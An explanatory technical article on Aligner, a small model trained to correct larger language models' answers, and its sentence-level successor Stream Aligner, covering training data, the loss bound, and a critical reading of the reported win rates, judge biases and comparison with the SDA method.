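# Aligner: a small model trained to correct the answers of larger language models

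## What Aligner does and how the corrector is trained

Aligner is a method for improving a large language model's answers without changing the model itself. A second, usually much smaller language model, the *corrector*, reads the user's question and the draft answer from the large model, the *upstream model*. It then writes a revised answer, which the user sees instead of the draft. The PKU-Alignment group at Peking University released the method in February 2024 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that December. The correctors Aligner-2B, Aligner-7B and Aligner-13B have two, seven and thirteen billion parameters, which are the numbers (or weights) adjusted during training.

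Developers can shape a model's answers in several ways after its initial training on large amounts of text. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they collect questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a question $x$ and a target answer $y$, training lowers $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that answer.

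Other methods start from *preference data*: two answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues label helpfulness and harmlessness separately, since an answer can be clear but dangerous, or safe but useless. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

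The usual target is the "3H" standard, which Askell and colleagues set out in 2021. A helpful answer gives the user what they need, a harmless one contains nothing toxic or dangerous, and an honest one does not mislead.

SFT, RLHF and DPO all change the model's weights. Someone who can only send text to a model and get text back through a company's API cannot use any of these methods unless the company offers it as a service. A moderation filter works without access to the weights, but Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligner* that filters tend to replace the whole answer, including the parts that were fine, with a stock refusal.

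### Correcting as the easier task

Aligner is based on the idea that correcting an answer is easier to learn than writing a good one from scratch. The draft already supplies the subject matter and most of the wording, so the corrector has to supply only the *correctional residual*, the difference between the draft and a better version. Ji and colleagues argue that a small model is enough for that. Their argument is most convincing for faults of tone, such as an insult or a needlessly curt refusal. Correcting the wrong dose of a medicine requires medical knowledge, and a small model probably has less of it than the large one it is correcting.

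The two-model design is older than Aligner. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck and colleagues (2022) paired a generator, which produces a first attempt, with a separately trained corrector, which refines it. They found that the corrector helped even when it was much smaller than the generator. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), their corrector learned from examples in which one attempt at a task had a higher-valued alternative. Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) showed in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* that a 250-million-parameter corrector could substantially improve a 62-billion-parameter model's outputs on four text-generation tasks, without access to the larger model's weights. The Peking group applied the design to safety and general helpfulness. Their paper was titled *Achieving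 Efficient Alignment through Weak-to-Strong Correction* in February 2024 and *Efficient Alignment by Learning to Correct* in its NeurIPS version. Ngweta and colleagues independently proposed the similarly named "aligners" in March 2024. These are also separate models that fix another model's answers, but they learn from purely synthetic data.

### The training data

The corrector is trained on *query-answer-correction triples*, each made up of a question, an original answer and a better answer. Ji and colleagues took questions from public collections, including the Stanford Alpaca instructions, ChatGPT conversations shared by users, and HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. After removing duplicates and poor entries, they had about 27,000 questions. Eight open models wrote the original answers: Alpaca-7B, three sizes of Vicuna, two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and two Llama 2 models that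 the group had fine-tuned on the Alpaca data. This produced 57,000 question-answer pairs, and about 50,000 triples remained after correction and a final round of filtering.

GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat just under 7%. These shares add up to about 77%, and Ji and colleagues do not account for the rest. Some of the remainder may be answers that needed no correction, because the group kept any original answer that already met their principles (14 of them for harmlessness).

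The human annotators worked in two steps. They first wrote a harmless version of the answer, then used both it and the original to write a final correction that was also meant to be helpful. GPT-4 received the question, the answer, the rules and a critique naming the rules that the answer broke. Its instructions were to neutralize the harmful content with as few changes as possible, add no outside information, and leave a harmless answer alone. Llama2-70B-Chat got nearly the same instructions. These instructions were almost entirely about harm, although the worked example in the prompt does replace some tips on revenge with constructive advice. Anyone who copies the method mainly to get more helpful answers should probably rewrite the instructions.

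The term "weak-to-strong" also needs qualifying because of who wrote the corrections. A 7B corrector is far weaker than GPT-4, but it learned much of its editing from GPT-4. When it improves a GPT-4 answer, some of the improvement comes from GPT-4's own editing skill. The user still gets a better answer, but the results are poor evidence of what a small model could do without learning from a strong model or humans.

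A developer without triples can train a corrector on ordinary preference data, using the rejected answer as the original and the preferred answer as the correction. Ji and colleagues did this with the public preference datasets HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback. They preferred triples, however, because two answers written separately may have almost no sentences in common, so these pairs teach the corrector to replace answers more than to edit them. They first released 20,000 of their triples and a 7B corrector online. In January 2025 they added AlignerTails, a larger dataset that includes material from GPT-4o and also covers mathematics, planning and summarization.

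### The loss and what it guarantees

The correctors in the NeurIPS version start from Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, and the preprint also has a 70B one. Write $x$ for the query, $y_o$ for the original answer and $y_c$ for the correction, and let $\mu_\phi(y_c|y_o,x)$ be the probability that a corrector with weights $\phi$ turns that draft into that correction. Training minimizes the average over the set of triples $\mathcal{M}$:

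$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c|y_o,x)\right]$$

Ji and colleagues trained the corrector by supervised fine-tuning. They changed one line of the standard code so that the prompt contains the question, the draft answer and a request to edit the pair to be more helpful and harmless, with the correction as the target. For the 7B and 13B correctors, they made three passes over the data on eight A800 GPUs. Their batch settings give 256 question-draft-correction triples per update, and fewer than 600 updates in total. Training uses only the text of the upstream model's drafts, not its weights. *Stream Aligner* (2025) uses a loss of the same form, but on single sentences instead of whole answers.

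The loss concerns the corrector alone, whereas the user cares about what the two models produce together. Call the probability that the pair ends up giving the answer $y_c$ to the query $\pi'(y_c|x)$. Any draft might lead there, so the probability is a sum over all drafts $y_k$ that the upstream model $\pi_\theta$ could write, and a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them:

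$$\pi'(y_c|x) = \sum_{k} \mu_\phi(y_c|y_k,x)\,\pi_\theta(y_k|x) \;\geq\; \mu_\phi(y_c|y_o,x)\,\pi_\theta(y_o|x)$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the inequality round, and averaging over the triples gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}[\log \pi'(y_c|x)] \;\leq\; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}[\log \mu_\phi(y_c|y_o,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}[\log \pi_\theta(y_o|x)]$$

On the left is the SFT loss of the combined system. On the right is the corrector's loss plus a term that does not contain $\phi$, which training can therefore ignore. Minimizing the corrector's loss thus minimizes an upper bound on the loss of the whole system. (The February preprint left out the sum and treated the product for a single draft as the full probability. The NeurIPS version put this right. Welleck and colleagues had written the same sum in 2022.)

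Suppose the upstream model can write only two drafts, A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and the corrector turns A into the target answer with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1. The combined system gives the target with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, a loss of 1.71 (in natural logarithms). If the training file contains only draft A, the bound counts only the path through A, which has probability 0.10, so the bound is 2.30, above the true loss.

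If further training on draft A raises the probability of fixing it to 0.9 but leaves the corrector unable to fix B, the bound falls from 2.30 to 1.71. The combined probability is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.18. Lowering the bound limits how high the system's loss can be but doesn't ensure that the loss falls. Ji and colleagues write that optimizing the bound "ensures" that the system learns the corrections effectively, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this.

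The bound is tight when nearly all of the target's probability comes through the recorded draft, for instance because the upstream model almost always writes that draft. It is loose when many different drafts could lead to the same correction, as is usual with real language models. If the upstream model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 100-token draft a probability of one half, that exact draft has a probability of about one in $10^{30}$. It contributes 69 to the bound, and the corrector's own term may be small by comparison. The bound leaves out the many slightly different drafts that would have served just as well.

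This matters most when the corrector is used with an upstream model that contributed nothing to its training data. The inequality still holds if GPT-4 replaces $\pi_\theta$. But the recorded drafts came from Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 models, and GPT-4 might almost never write them, so the inequality gives almost no information about what the corrector does to the drafts GPT-4 does write. The corrector may well work on those too, because bad answers from different models resemble one another. The evidence for this is empirical and comes from the group's tests on unseen models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

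### Learning to copy first

A corrector that rewrites everything will eventually damage a good answer. To teach it not to make unnecessary changes, Ji and colleagues tried a warm-up stage that replaces the triples with query-answer-answer data, in which the target is the original answer. This produces an "identity" corrector that copies its input, which is then trained on the triples.

This approach was modeled on the residual network, an image-recognition design in which each block of layers passes its input forward along a shortcut and learns only what to add to it. If nothing needs adding, the block can output zero and the input passes through unchanged. The comparison with Aligner is loose because a residual network has the shortcut built in and literally adds to the input, while the corrector generates the entire answer again, token by token, and copies only because training has made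 copying likely. Nothing in its architecture prevents it from introducing errors into a passage that was already right.

One example from Ji and colleagues shows the intended behavior. A user abusively demands a social security number in order to steal an identity. Llama2-70B-Chat refuses, explains that it cannot give out personal information or assist with illegal activity, and then reprimands the user for their language. The corrector keeps the refusal and explanation nearly word for word, drops the reprimand, and suggests that the user protect their own data and bank account and consult a financial advisor or the police if needed. The corrector keeps almost nothing from an Alpaca-7B draft that lists ways to hurt someone.

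It is less clear how much the warm-up helps. In the preprint, the group compared correctors that used 0, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 of the 50,000 examples for copying, and concluded that 10,000, or 20%, was best. But on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, the corrector with no warm-up produced more helpful revisions of the two Llama 2 models' answers than the correctors with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 copying examples.

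The margins are also strange. When Alpaca-7B's corrected answers to BeaverTails, another set of test questions, were compared for harmlessness, using 1,000 copying examples beat using none by 47 points (wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons). Using 5,000 beat using 1,000 by 47 points, and also beat using none by 47. If harmlessness had improved steadily with each increase, we would expect the last margin to be much larger, although margins of this kind need not add up exactly.

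The NeurIPS version replaces these comparisons with curves of Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess, for warm-up shares of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Ji and colleagues put the peak at "10k to 50k", although the largest share, half of a 50,000-example dataset, is only 25,000 examples. They note that finding the right share is hard and requires extra training, and in the preprint they say that they usually skip the warm-up and train on the triples directly. A builder can reasonably do the same, and try the warm-up if the corrector changes good answers unnecessarily.

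### How the corrector settles how much to change

Ji and colleagues also examined how a trained Aligner-7B balances copying and correcting. They extracted a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) that tracks how strongly it is correcting rather than copying. They then measured activity along this direction in every layer while the model wrote the first tokens of its output. Activity was high when the model went on to change the original answer considerably and low when it mostly copied it, with a visible boundary between the early and later layers. They conclude that the early layers determine how far to depart from the original answer, based on its quality, and that the middle and late layers carry this out.

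A second experiment tested whether the direction has a causal effect. The group added varying amounts of the vector to the corrector's activations, or subtracted them, and measured how similar the output was to the draft using the Levenshtein ratio, which is based on the number of single-character edits separating two texts. The output ranged from a copy of the draft to a much heavier revision than normal. Average similarity changed almost linearly with the amount added or subtracted ($R^2$ of about 0.93).

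The steering result is stronger evidence than the scans. The scans show only that activity in certain layers correlates with heavier editing, while the steering result shows that the network represents the extent of correction in a form that can be adjusted. Someone running their own corrector could in principle use the vector to reduce editing when the upstream model's answers are mostly good. However, the Levenshtein ratio only counts changed characters, and a heavier edit can just as easily make an answer worse.

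## How to tell whether the corrections improve answers

To find out whether a corrector's edits help, Ji and colleagues give a judge the upstream model's draft and the corrected version and ask which is better. The judge is usually GPT-4, and it compares helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Most of the "improvement" percentages published for Aligner are *net win rates* from such comparisons:

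$$\omega = \frac{N_w - N_l}{N_w + N_l + N_e} \times 100\%$$

Here $N_w$ is the number of questions on which the corrected answer won, $N_l$ the number on which it lost, and $N_e$ the number of ties. For example, 300 wins, 170 losses and 230 ties on 700 questions would give (300 − 170)/700, or 18.6%. When Aligner-7B corrected GPT-4's answers to BeaverTails questions, the result was 284 wins, 154 losses and 259 ties, which is also 18.6%.

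Ji and colleagues describe this as an 18.6% increase in helpfulness, but the figure doesn't measure how much better the answers became. The judge picks a winner without measuring the margin, so a correction that makes a sentence slightly smoother counts as much as one that turns a bad answer into a good one. The figure also differs from the share of answers that improved, which was 41% in this case, while 22% got worse.

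A corrector that improved 130 answers and left the other 570 alone would also score 18.6%, and most developers would prefer it to one that makes 154 answers worse. The raw counts, which the preprint gives, are therefore worth checking. On Llama2-70B-Chat's answers to BeaverTails, Aligner-7B won 304 comparisons for helpfulness and lost 268, for a net win rate of 5.2%. It made 38% of the answers less helpful. On Alpaca-7B's answers to HarmfulQA, it won 495 comparisons for harmlessness, tied 205 and lost none.

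With 700 questions, chance also matters. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the net win rate is the average score, and its standard error (with $\omega$ as a fraction and $N$ questions) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{N_w+N_l}{N}-\omega^2\right)}$$

The standard error is about 2.9 points for the GPT-4 result, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 13% to 24%. For Llama2-70B-Chat's 5.2% improvement, the interval runs from about −1.5% to 12%, so it includes zero.

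### The 11-model experiment

In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained one corrector of each size and used them to correct the answers of 11 upstream models, with no further training for any of those models. They used five sets of test questions. *E-Dialogue* contains short messages about emotional situations, and the judge compares the empathy of the replies. In *DialogSum*, the task is to summarize conversations, although its column in the results table is labelled "reasoning". *BeaverTails* has 700 questions in 14 categories of harm, and the group drew another 700 from the 1,960 harmful questions in *HarmfulQA*. *TruthfulQA* tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

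These are the net win rates for Aligner-7B, in percent:

| Upstream model | BeaverTails, helpful | HarmfulQA, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, harmless | TruthfulQA | Empathy | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 28.0 | −1.2 | 27.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 6.8 |
| Claude 2 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 30.3 | 42.1 | 2.0 | 90.4 | 10.4 |
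| Beaver-7B | 21.9 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 98.3 | 83.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | 34.9 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 70.7 | 11.8 | 99.4 | 78.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 26.4 | 12.0 | 15.9 | 29.3 | 2.7 | 95.4 | 73.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 37.6 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 18.9 | 2.7 | 94.0 | 49.5 |
| Vicuna-33B | 51.0 | −1.0 | 55.9 | 33.6 | 3.2 | 89.3 | 58.5 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 19.9 | −5.7 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.8 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 20.1 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 1.7 | 96.6 | 70.8 |
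| Llama2-70B-Chat | 5.2 | −6.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 95.0 | 70.1 |
| **Average** | 27.6 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 4.0 | 82.5 | 55.2 |

The paper gives two headline figures for helpfulness, both correctly calculated but for different tasks. The abstract's 68.9% is the mean of the averages for empathy (82.5) and summaries (55.2). The 21.9% in the body is the mean of the helpfulness averages on BeaverTails (27.6) and HarmfulQA (16.1). For harmlessness, the body gives 23.8%, the mean of 21.2 and 26.4, and the abstract's 22.8% looks like a slip. The preprint's abstract gives GPT-4's results as 26.9% for helpfulness and 17.5% for harmlessness, but the table has them the other way round.

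"Helpful" has a narrow meaning on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, because a model shouldn't simply answer most of the questions. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asks for brothels in Tokyo that are open to foreigners, and GPT-4 replies in one sentence that it can't assist. The corrector also refuses, but adds remarks on the law and consent and suggests meeting people through local events and community groups. A judge may well call this more helpful than a bare refusal, though the user still hasn't got what they asked for. The 21.9% is therefore weak evidence of how a corrector would affect answers to questions about cooking or tax.

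The previous section left open whether a corrector works on models whose drafts were not in its training data. Aligner-7B was trained on drafts from six of the 11 upstream models, and on these two datasets its net win rate for helpfulness averages 22.6% for those six. For the other five (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Beaver-7B and Llama2-70B-Chat) it averages 21.0%, but this falls to 10% without Claude 2. For harmlessness, the averages are 29.7% for the six and 16.7% for the five. The corrections do carry over to new models, but the gain for any one of them could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

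### Weak spots

On HarmfulQA, Aligner-7B made the answers of three upstream models less helpful on balance: Vicuna-33B (−1.0%), Llama2-7B-Chat (−5.7%) and Llama2-70B-Chat (−6.6%). Each of these losses could be due to chance, though the last only barely. The loss for Llama2-70B-Chat is probably real, however, because 7B correctors trained on less data did even worse on that model's answers (−22.8% with 20,000 triples, −20.6% with 30,000 and −11.0% with 40,000). Ji and colleagues point out that Llama2-70B-Chat was already strong and had written some of the training corrections, which left little room for the corrector to improve its answers.

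A larger corrector helps here. Aligner-13B and the preprint's 70B corrector both have positive results for all three models. But larger correctors aren't always better. For helpfulness on the two harm datasets, the 70B corrector averages 30.8%, Aligner-7B 21.9% and Aligner-13B only 20.2%. Aligner-13B also improved Alpaca-7B's answers far less than Aligner-7B did (6.0% against 36.5%). Some of the 13B figures need checking, because the preprint gives identical counts of wins, ties and losses for the correctors trained on 40,000 and 50,000 triples when they were tested with the three Vicuna models on HarmfulQA. Two separately trained correctors are very unlikely to match on every count, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

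More training data didn't steadily help either, although Ji and colleagues report progressive improvements between 20,000 and 50,000 triples. Averaged over the 11 models, the 7B correctors score 20.7%, 14.5%, 19.8% and 21.9% for helpfulness as the data grows, and 23.6%, 18.4%, 21.1% and 23.8% for harmlessness. The corrector trained on 20,000 triples does nearly as well as the one trained on 50,000. For the harmlessness of Claude 2's answers, it scored 29.0%, while the one trained on 30,000 scored only 0.6%. Results can evidently vary a lot between training runs, so someone building a corrector should test the finished model instead of relying on the published averages.

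The results for honesty are modest. The NeurIPS abstract describes Aligner as "effectively reducing hallucination", meaning invented facts, but on TruthfulQA Aligner-7B changed the honesty score by −1.2% for GPT-4, 0.0% for GPT-3.5 and +2.0% for Claude 2. Only Alpaca-7B, Beaver-7B and Llama2-70B-Chat gained 9% or more. The more cautious claim in the body of the paper, that Aligner doesn't add false information, fits these numbers better.

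The empathy results are the hardest to interpret, and they make up half of the 68.9%. In the preprint, Ji and colleagues had already tested the ordinary Aligner-7B on messages from the same source. It made the answers less empathetic for GPT-4 (−10.1%) and Llama2-70B-Chat (−17.9%), and left Alpaca-7B's about the same (−0.2%). They then trained it further on 4,300 empathy examples, which took under half an hour, and the results rose to 51.3% for GPT-4, 35.9% for Llama2-70B-Chat and 95.2% for Alpaca-7B. But the further training also lowered the net win rate for helpfulness on Llama2-70B-Chat's answers from 20.4% to 3.0%.

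The NeurIPS table gives Aligner-7B 27.7%, 95.0% and 99.4% for the same three upstream models. Extra training data, different instructions to the judge or a different selection of messages could explain the change. Until the cause is known, it would be unwise to expect a corrector trained only on the safety triples to improve empathy by close to 82%.

Comparing corrected answers with a bigger model's uncorrected ones gives a rough idea of how large the improvement is. In the preprint, corrected answers from Llama2-7B-Chat beat uncorrected ones from Llama2-13B-Chat by 7.2 points for helpfulness and 21.7 for harmlessness. Corrected answers from Llama2-13B-Chat lost to uncorrected ones from Llama2-70B-Chat by 5.6 points for helpfulness and 2.3 for harmlessness.

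### Can the judge be trusted?

GPT-4 judged the answers and had also written many of the corrections used to train the corrector. If GPT-4 gives higher ratings to text that resembles its own, it would favor the answers of a corrector that has learned its style. This bias would matter most when the original answer comes from a model like Alpaca-7B. When GPT-4 wrote the original answer, the bias could equally favor that answer.

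The instructions to the judge may also make the improvements look larger than they are. Ji and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid calling two answers equal whenever possible. The forced choices should roughly cancel out if GPT-4 has no bias, but even a slight preference for one style would turn many near-ties into wins for that style.

A more specific worry is that language models acting as judges often prefer longer answers. According to Ji and colleagues' figures, correction made GPT-4's answers 61% longer and more than tripled the length of Claude 2's. Claude 2 also shows by far the largest helpfulness gains on the two harm datasets. The judge may have been rewarding length, but the gains could also be real if Claude 2 often refused in a sentence and the corrector added something useful.

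The Llama2-Chat results are evidence that length doesn't explain all of the improvement. Those models' corrected answers were shorter than the originals but still won on BeaverTails, by about 20 points for the 7B and 13B models and 5 for the 70B. The researchers also told the judge to watch for wordy and redundant answers when comparing helpfulness. However, they don't say which size of corrector produced the length figures, so we can't match those figures exactly to the win rates.

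Ji and colleagues also address doubts about the judge with a double-blind human comparison, in which the raters didn't know which answer was the corrected one. This is better evidence than another automatic judge would provide, but it covers only Aligner-2B and four upstream models. Those four don't include Claude 2, where the suspicion about length is strongest. The GPT-4 figures reported with the human comparison match those for HarmfulQA, so the comparison probably used harmful questions rather than everyday ones.

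The preprint describes an earlier, weaker human check, in which annotators verified GPT-4's verdicts after reading its reasoning. On samples of 100 to 500 cases, quality inspectors agreed with the research team 85% of the time and with the annotators 82% of the time, and the annotators agreed with the team 80% of the time. These rates measure agreement among people, so they don't show how often GPT-4's verdicts match those of someone who hasn't read its reasoning.

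The public leaderboard *AlpacaEval* compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of a fixed reference model. Its "length-controlled" win rate accounts for length more directly, through a statistical adjustment. Ji and colleagues report that adding Aligner-2B to GPT-4 Turbo raised this rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, just above GPT-4 Omni's 57.5%. These are ordinary win rates, in which 50% means equal to the reference model, so they aren't comparable with the net win rates above. The 3.3-point gain is much smaller than the headline figures, but it is probably a better guide to how much a small corrector could improve a strong model's everyday answers in 2024.

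### A later comparison

Xia and Deng (2025), in *SDA*, tested Aligner-7B as a rival to their own method. They also work at Peking University, but they weren't part of the Aligner team. Their method, *Steering-Driven Distribution Alignment*, trains nothing. The upstream model first writes an answer, and GPT-4.1 scores it from 0 to 100. The model then writes a new answer, and for each token SDA compares two sets of probabilities: $P_1$, given the question alone, and $P_2$, given the question plus an instruction such as to be harmless. It exaggerates the effect of the instruction:

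$$\log P = \log P_2 + k\,a\,(\log P_2 - \log P_1)$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall strength, and $a$ depends on the score. A perfect first answer gives $a = 0$, so the instruction has only its normal effect. A score of 50 gives $a \approx 0.46$, and a score of 20 gives 0.96. SDA also chooses tokens less randomly where the two sets of probabilities differ most. SDA needs the token probabilities, so it doesn't suit models that return only text.

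Xia and Deng used eight upstream models: the three Llama2-Chat models, two Vicuna models, and three Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They calculated net win rates on the same five datasets, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows SDA's average lead, in points, over the uncorrected answers and over those corrected by Aligner-7B.

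| | Lead over uncorrected answers | Lead over Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Summaries | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| BeaverTails, helpful | 37.7 | 38.1 |
| HarmfulQA, helpful | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| BeaverTails, harmless | 13.1 | −0.5 |
| HarmfulQA, harmless | 9.8 | −1.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 28.7 |

SDA clearly beat Aligner-7B on helpfulness and honesty. The two roughly tied on harmlessness overall, but the results varied widely between models. Aligner-7B was ahead on both datasets for all three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, by as much as 16 points, and for Vicuna-7B, by 17 and 25 points. SDA was ahead for all three Llama2-Chat models.

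The result may make SDA look better than it is, because GPT-4.1 was both the judge and the source of the scores that set SDA's strength. Xia and Deng also report results without the comparisons spoiled by gibberish from the upstream model. Leaving these out raises SDA's helpfulness lead over Aligner-7B on Vicuna-13B's BeaverTails answers from 9.1 to 61.9 points, so the size of the lead depends heavily on which answers are excluded. The table above uses all the answers.

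Comparing the two columns also indirectly tests Aligner. SDA's lead on harmlessness disappears once Aligner-7B has corrected the answers, which suggests that the corrector made them safer, even when they came from models released about a year after it. On empathy, honesty and BeaverTails helpfulness, SDA's lead is almost the same with and without the corrector. Aligner-7B may still have improved some of those answers, but not enough to overtake SDA's.

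For all eight models, SDA's lead on summaries is larger over the corrected answers than over the uncorrected ones. The simplest explanation is that the corrector made the summaries worse. This isn't proof, because the judge scored answers in pairs, and an SDA summary's score may have depended on the summary it was paired with. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the 98.8% that Ji and colleagues report for Aligner-7B on Llama2-7B-Chat's summaries. For that model, SDA led the uncorrected summaries by 23.4 points and the corrected ones by 41.6. Xia and Deng told their judge to reward concision as well as accuracy, so a corrector that adds explanation could have lost points for it. Before using Aligner for summaries, it would be worth comparing the drafts and the corrections directly on one's own material.

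## Stream Aligner: correcting one sentence at a time

A corrector that works on whole answers can't start until the upstream model has finished its draft, so the user sees nothing until then. On a hard task such as a mathematics problem, one early mistake can also spoil the rest of the draft. The small corrector then has to redo the remaining steps alone, even if the upstream model is much better at mathematics. Hantao Lou, Jiaming Ji and two colleagues at Peking University tried to fix both problems in *Stream Aligner*, which came out in January 2025.

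### The correction loop

Stream Aligner corrects each sentence before the upstream model writes the next one. Call the question $q$ and the finished part of the answer the prefix $p$, which is empty at first. One correction round has four steps:

1. The upstream model reads $q$ and $p$ and writes the next sentence, $y^1$.
2. The corrector reads $q$, $p$ and $y^1$ and writes its own version, $y^2$, which may be a copy or a rewrite.
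3. The program adds $y^2$ to the end of $p$ and discards $y^1$.
4. If $y^2$ is empty or $p$ has reached the length limit (4,096 tokens in the experiments), $p$ becomes the final answer. Otherwise the next round begins.

Suppose a user asks how many pencils are left after a school buys 7 boxes of 12 and hands out 50. The upstream model's first sentence gives 7 × 12 as 74, and the corrector changes this to 84. The upstream model receives only the corrected version, so it subtracts 50 from 84 and gets 34. The corrector copies this sentence unchanged because it is right. Without the first correction, the upstream model would probably have subtracted 50 from 74 and answered 24. A whole-answer corrector would then have had to fix the multiplication and redo the subtraction. If the error had come in the first step of a ten-step solution, it might have had to redo the other nine.

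In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) found that once a model has written something incorrect, the text that follows is more likely to be factually wrong too. Like Stream Aligner, their system, Streaming-VR, uses a second model to check and correct the text during generation.

The loop can spread the corrector's mistakes in the same way. If the corrector changes a correct 84 to 74, the upstream model will build on 74. The corrector also gets only what came before the current sentence as context, and it can't revise an earlier sentence that the user has already read.

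### Access to the upstream model

Aligner needs only an upstream model that takes in text and returns text. Stream Aligner also needs the model to continue an answer from a supplied opening, which developers call *prefilling*. This is easy with an open model on one's own hardware, but support varies among companies' APIs. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, only Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a prefill, and later models return an error. On the older models, a prefill switches off extended thinking, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a beta setting that makes the model start its answer with a supplied prefix, and Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes a similar setting for its Qwen models.

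With other models, a developer could paste the corrected text into the user's message and ask for the next sentence. But the model might start again or rephrase that text, so the program would have to check each reply. Lou and colleagues tested only open Llama models, so they did not measure how well this workaround performs.

### Sentence-level training data

Each training example contains a question, a prefix, the upstream model's next sentence and a better version of that sentence. For general questions, Lou and colleagues drew 20,000 prompts from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, 10,000 from its harmless part and 10,000 from its red-team part, which contains attempts to provoke bad answers. Removing duplicates left 22,495 prompts. For mathematics, they used 3,504 training questions from the first three difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

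Alpaca-7B and four Llama 2 and Llama 3 models wrote the original sentences. GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat corrected them, with instructions to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones. Human writers contributed to the corrections in the Aligner data but not to these.

In one of the mathematics examples, the task is to find the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. The upstream model sets out the conversion to base 10 correctly but gets 2989. The correction shows every term of the sum and gives 2485. Both numbers leave a remainder of 5, so the wrong sum would still have led to the right final answer. The tests score only final answers, so they would not measure this kind of improvement.

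### Results by correction round

For the main test on general questions, Lou and colleagues used a 2B corrector with Llama2-70B-Chat and asked GPT-4 to compare the result with Llama2-70B-Chat's own answers. These are the net win rates in percent after each round, counting from 0:

| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9 | −30.6 |
| 1 | 63.2 | −29.2 |
| 2 | 70.9 | −32.7 |
| 3 | 76.1 | 9.7 |
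| 4 | 73.4 | −23.1 |
| 5 | 62.7 | −13.0 |
| 6 | 51.0 | −12.0 |
| 7 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| 8 | 27.9 | 20.0 |
| 9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 22.2 |

Helpfulness peaks in round 3, while harmlessness is negative in six of the seven rounds before round 7. No single round has the best score for both. The abstract of *Stream Aligner* on the AAAI conference's website reports improvements of 76.1% in helpfulness, from round 3, and 36.0% in harmlessness, from round 7. The abstracts of the preprint and of the AAAI paper itself give 41.2% and 36.0%, both from round 7. The AAAI paper leaves out the table but includes a chart of both scores by round.

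The judge seems to have compared the text produced by each round with a complete answer from Llama2-70B-Chat. Lou and colleagues note that the output is short in the early rounds, and they attribute the later fall in helpfulness to wordiness. As in the Aligner tests, they had told the judge to watch for wordiness, so part of the lead in round 3 may be a reward for brevity. The loop normally runs until the answer is finished, so the later rounds are probably a better guide than the peak. By round 10, the helpfulness lead has shrunk to 9.9%.

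The harmlessness scores vary too much between rounds to be fully reliable. The score rises by 42 points between rounds 2 and 3 and then falls by 33, while the standard error of a net win rate on 700 test questions is at most 3.8 points. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation methods.

The scores appear to rest on far fewer than 700 comparisons, because most of them equal fractions with small denominators. For example, 36.0% is 9/25, 22.2% is 2/9 and −23.1% is −3/13. Of the 21 harmlessness scores after at least one round of generation (including those for a variant of the method described below), 19 equal a fraction with a denominator of 31 or less, when we would expect about six to do so by chance. Perhaps the calculation left out ties. If 36.0% comes from 25 comparisons without ties, its 95% interval runs from about −1% to 73%.

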